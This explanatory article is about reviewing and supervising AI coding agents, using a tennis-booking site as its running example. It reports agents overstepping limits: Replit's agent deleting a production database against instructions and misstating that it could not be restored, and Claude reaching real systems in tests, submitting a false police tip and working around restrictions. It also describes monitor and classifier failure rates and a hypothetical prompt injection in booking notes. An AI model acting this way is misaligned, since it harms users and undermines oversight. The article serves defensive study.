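Suppose an author model leaves a fault in 100 of every 1,000 changes, and a reviewer model misses 20% of faults overall. If the reviewer is no more likely to miss the author's faults than any others, 20 faulty changes get through review. But if the two models tend to overlook the same faults, the reviewer may miss 60% of the author's, and 60 faulty changes get through.

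The reviewer may miss more than 20% of an agent's own mistakes, even if that rate is accurate for faults that people planted in a test. An agent corrects the mistakes it notices before it submits its work, so those that remain are mostly ones it couldn't see, and a reviewer built on the same model is likely to have trouble with the same things. If the agent took "Bookings in New Zealand show the wrong date" to mean only the booking page, the reviewer may do the same and never look at the emails.

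Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly. An experiment would have to vary both the author model and the reviewer model on the same tasks, and Monperrus lists that as a question for future research. Several results give partial evidence:

- Shen and colleagues found miss rates of 45% to 78%, so a rate of 60% is plausible for faults that survive testing. But the changes came from many different agents, and the researchers didn't compare a model's own faults with those of others.
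- When they had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, it reached the same verdict every time. Running the same reviewer again may therefore add little.
- Kwon's experiment points the other way. A pipeline with two passes found planted defects in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 14 of 24 for a pipeline with one. But the attempts were repeats of only eight cases, and the difference wasn't significant once Kwon accounted for that.
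- Osmani describes an engineer who ran four different AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. This could mean that the tools find different faults, or that many of their comments are false alarms, which would rarely coincide.

Teams often have an agent review its own code, the arrangement with the greatest risk of shared errors. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own. Using a model from a different company as the reviewer is a sensible precaution, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes. It also helps to give the reviewer the original issue without the author's explanation, so that it has to work out the requirements for itself.

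### What automatic checks can take over

Fatigue and confident summaries don't affect the results of tests, static analysis or proofs. A formatting program can settle arguments about spacing, and a type checker can catch code that passes a customer's name instead of a price. Static analysis can also enforce some design rules, such as allowing only the payments code to contact the payment company. Once a team has such a check, reviewers no longer need to look for that problem.

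A test checks only the cases that someone thought of, while a formal proof shows that code meets a precise specification for every possible input. A computer can check each step of the proof. For the tennis site, a proof could show that two customers can never hold confirmed bookings for the same court at the same time.

Even a proof depends on its assumptions. If the specification assumes that the payment company always confirms within a minute, the proof doesn't cover a confirmation that takes two. A person still has to check whether the assumption is true and whether the specification describes what the club wants. Reading a page of requirements is usually easier than reading a thousand lines of code, so proofs could save reviewers a lot of time where the requirements are clear.

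### Matching the review to the risk

Teams can save their reviewers' attention for changes where a mistake would do serious harm. Osmani suggests considering what happens if the code breaks, how long the team will keep it and how many people need to understand it. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure and interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area. CodeRabbit ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review.

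For the tennis site, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Automatic checks | AI review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on the help page | Spelling and links | One reviewer | A random sample |
| Monthly income report | Tests with known totals | One reviewer | The developer compares a month with the treasurer's figures |
| Payments, refunds or access to bookings | Tests, types and a security scan | Two reviewers built on different models | The person who knows that code reads every line |

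The team should base these levels on what the code can affect, and shouldn't let the agent that wrote a change choose the level for it. The number of changed lines is a poor guide. Changing the 11 to a 10 in the site's payment hold alters one character, but could let the site sell the same court twice.

Many teams haven't worked out such rules. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Only 22% said their organisations track how many faults reach production, which is how a team would learn that it had put a change in the wrong row. Gill told Kerner that CodeRabbit records the faults each engineer introduces. An engineer who skips review on risky changes then needs a person to check their work until they make fewer mistakes.

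## How are agents supervised while they work?

Code reviewers read the diff an agent hands back, but the diff doesn't show everything the agent did to produce it. While fixing the dates on the tennis site, for example, an agent might install a package from the internet, use the site's database password to look up a booking, and send a test reminder to a real customer.

### The deleted database at Replit

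Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs apps for customers. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the app's live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it with a rollback.

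Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation, and even good models break some of the rules they receive. There was no separate development database, where the agent could have ignored him without touching the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

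### What the ordinary safeguards do

| Safeguard | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The harness shows a command to the developer and waits for a yes or no | The developer says yes without reading it |
| List of allowed commands | The harness runs listed commands without asking | One broad entry allows almost anything |
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | The agent works in a closed-off space that can't reach other files or the network unless someone opens a way through | Someone sets it up wrongly |
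| Limited credentials | The agent gets a password or key that opens only what the task needs | The agent finds a more powerful key lying around |
| Separate test and production systems | The agent works on a copy, and customers use the original | The copy still holds a key to the original |
| Log | The harness records each command and its result | Nobody reads the record |
| Backup | The team keeps a copy of the data from before the run | The copy is old, or the agent can delete that too |
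| Stop control | A person or a program halts the run | The damage is already done |

Approval prompts depend on somebody making a good decision when they appear, but isolation, limited credentials and separate systems still work when the developer is distracted and the model is wrong. If the agent on the tennis site can access only a copy with invented customers, the team can recover from its worst mistake by making a new copy, which takes a few minutes.

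Isolation takes effort to maintain, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. For instance, a fully isolated agent can't download a package, so the developer has to allow access to the package site and block everything else.

Lists of allowed commands are more convenient, but people make them too broad. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing commands by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many had allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or contact a website, so that rule comes close to allowing everything.

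### Approving every step

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely, but they may also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else.

Better evidence comes from an experiment, paid for by Anthropic, in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a model that automatically approves or blocks actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have helped very little, because they refused only six of the 116 commands it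 let through.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers failed to refuse about five out of six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, because they weren't working on their own projects and had no customers to lose. A developer guarding a live system might do much better. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people let its agent run longer without stopping it.

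Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. A developer who wants to keep them should save them for actions that are hard to undo. Two commands that could do lasting damage are much easier to spot among five prompts than among 100.

### Watching and interrupting

The alternative to approving each step is to let the agent run and interrupt when it goes wrong. Claude Code users move in this direction as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an analysis by Anthropic. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn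 is a stretch of work between messages from the user.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each command, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions weren't about danger, and the data don't show how many harmful actions people stopped by interrupting, or how many they missed.

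The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to have the user choose between approaches (35%), while 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. These questions are useful, but the agent asks them only when it recognises that it is unsure, so it won't ask if it has confidently mistaken the live database for the test copy.

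Watching works well for file edits, which the developer can reverse afterward, but badly for deletions, which may take less than a second. It also requires the developer's attention throughout the agent's turn. In The Decoder's account, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and those running several agents at once already miss moments when one needs their attention.

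The two methods suit different actions. A developer can reasonably watch the agent edit the booking page, or even let it work unattended, and still insist on approving anything that affects payments.

### Letting another model approve

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans have used a third method by default, called auto mode. It sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

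1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed, unless the rule is too broad.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the project's history makes them easy to review and reverse.
3. The classifier judges everything else before it runs, including most commands and any contact with the internet.

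The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it evaluates the action again, this time with reasoning. Anthropic tested this process on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
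| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also reverses some of the classifier's correct decisions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as something the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic's log of internal incidents contains several misunderstandings of this kind. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

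This explains why the classifier did better in the experiment with testers, where the commands were clearly dangerous and nobody had asked for anything like them. Vague requests are harder for it to judge. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, although another model did most of the labelling.

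Results from everyday use look better for auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, people chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems.

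When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

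A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, so whatever it does can look like something the user requested. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's own words are still available for comparison, and reviews the subagent's actions again when it finishes.

Auto mode is a large improvement for a developer who has turned off all the prompts, but Anthropic says it is arguably a step backwards for one who reads every command carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment. With a miss rate of 17%, auto mode lets through about one overstepping action in six, so the tennis team still shouldn't give the agent the password to the live database.

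### Tests that reached real systems

Isolation can fail too, even at companies that specialise in AI. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had reached real-world systems during safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In Anthropic's case, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the environment online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner.

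A team can guard against this mistake by testing the isolation before the run instead of trusting the description of it. For the tennis site, the developer could open a terminal inside the sandbox and confirm that attempts to load a website and connect to the live database both fail.

The four incidents also show that logs are valuable and that people easily overlook what is in them. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some runs with internet access, and the company did not discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

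In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a less serious group of cases, some involving US federal, state and local government websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

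The best-documented case is reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police confirmed that their system had marked the tip as spam and that it never reached an investigator. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

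Nobody had asked Claude to lie to the police, but the task told it to act on pages that nobody had checked, and nothing prevented it from submitting forms on them. Saved copies of the pages would have worked just as well for the test, and a form submitted on a saved copy would not have reached anyone.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence also makes a coding agent useful. When the agent on the tennis site saw its test fail, it kept trying until the test passed. The model has to distinguish a failed test, which is a good reason to try another way, from a refused password, which is usually a good reason to stop.

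Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent carry on, but it makes sense for a test, where little is lost if a run is interrupted.

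### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

An agent can also do harm because someone other than the developer told it to. A model receives the developer's request, the project's files and web pages as one stream of text, so it may mistake text in a file or web page for an instruction it should follow. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions where an agent will find them, which researchers call prompt injection. On the tennis site, a customer could use the notes of a booking to ask AI agents to send the customer list to an outside address. An agent that opened the booking to investigate a wrong date would read the message.

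AI companies train their models to resist such text, and Claude Code also scans what the agent reads and adds a warning when something looks suspicious. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist it. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. The Claude models tested were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
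|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, no approval checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's automatic review made a bigger difference, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI had updated that reviewer before Anthropic published the results, so the figure may be out of date. And because the test had only 72 different scenarios, even if no attacks succeeded, the success rate on new scenarios could be up to about 4%.

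Both the training and the warnings depend on a model recognizing that the text is hostile. Auto mode's classifier instead receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so neither the note in the booking nor the agent's own explanations can affect its decision. In this case, it receives a developer's request for a date fix and an agent's attempt to send a customer list to a stranger.

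The classifier still has to judge the action correctly, while isolation and limited credentials work without such a judgment. If the sandbox can reach only the package site, the agent can't send the list to the attacker's address. If the agent's copy of the site contains only invented customers, a stolen list would expose no real ones.

### Stopping and undoing a run

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. It also may not stop everything the agent started, such as a program running in the background, so the developer should check for anything still running.

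How much a team can undo depends on what the agent changed. Git can restore an edited file in seconds if someone committed the earlier version, but a database needs a backup. If the tennis site copies its bookings at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes them at 4 p.m., the team can restore the copy but loses any bookings made in those fourteen hours. With a copy made just before the agent's run, it would lose far less. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach, and the team should practise restoring it, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

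Some actions can't be undone. Suppose an agent testing the refund code emails 300 customers that the club has cancelled their bookings. The team can restore every booking from the backup, but the emails have already arrived, and some of those customers will have made other plans. The agent's copy of the site should therefore be unable to send real email.
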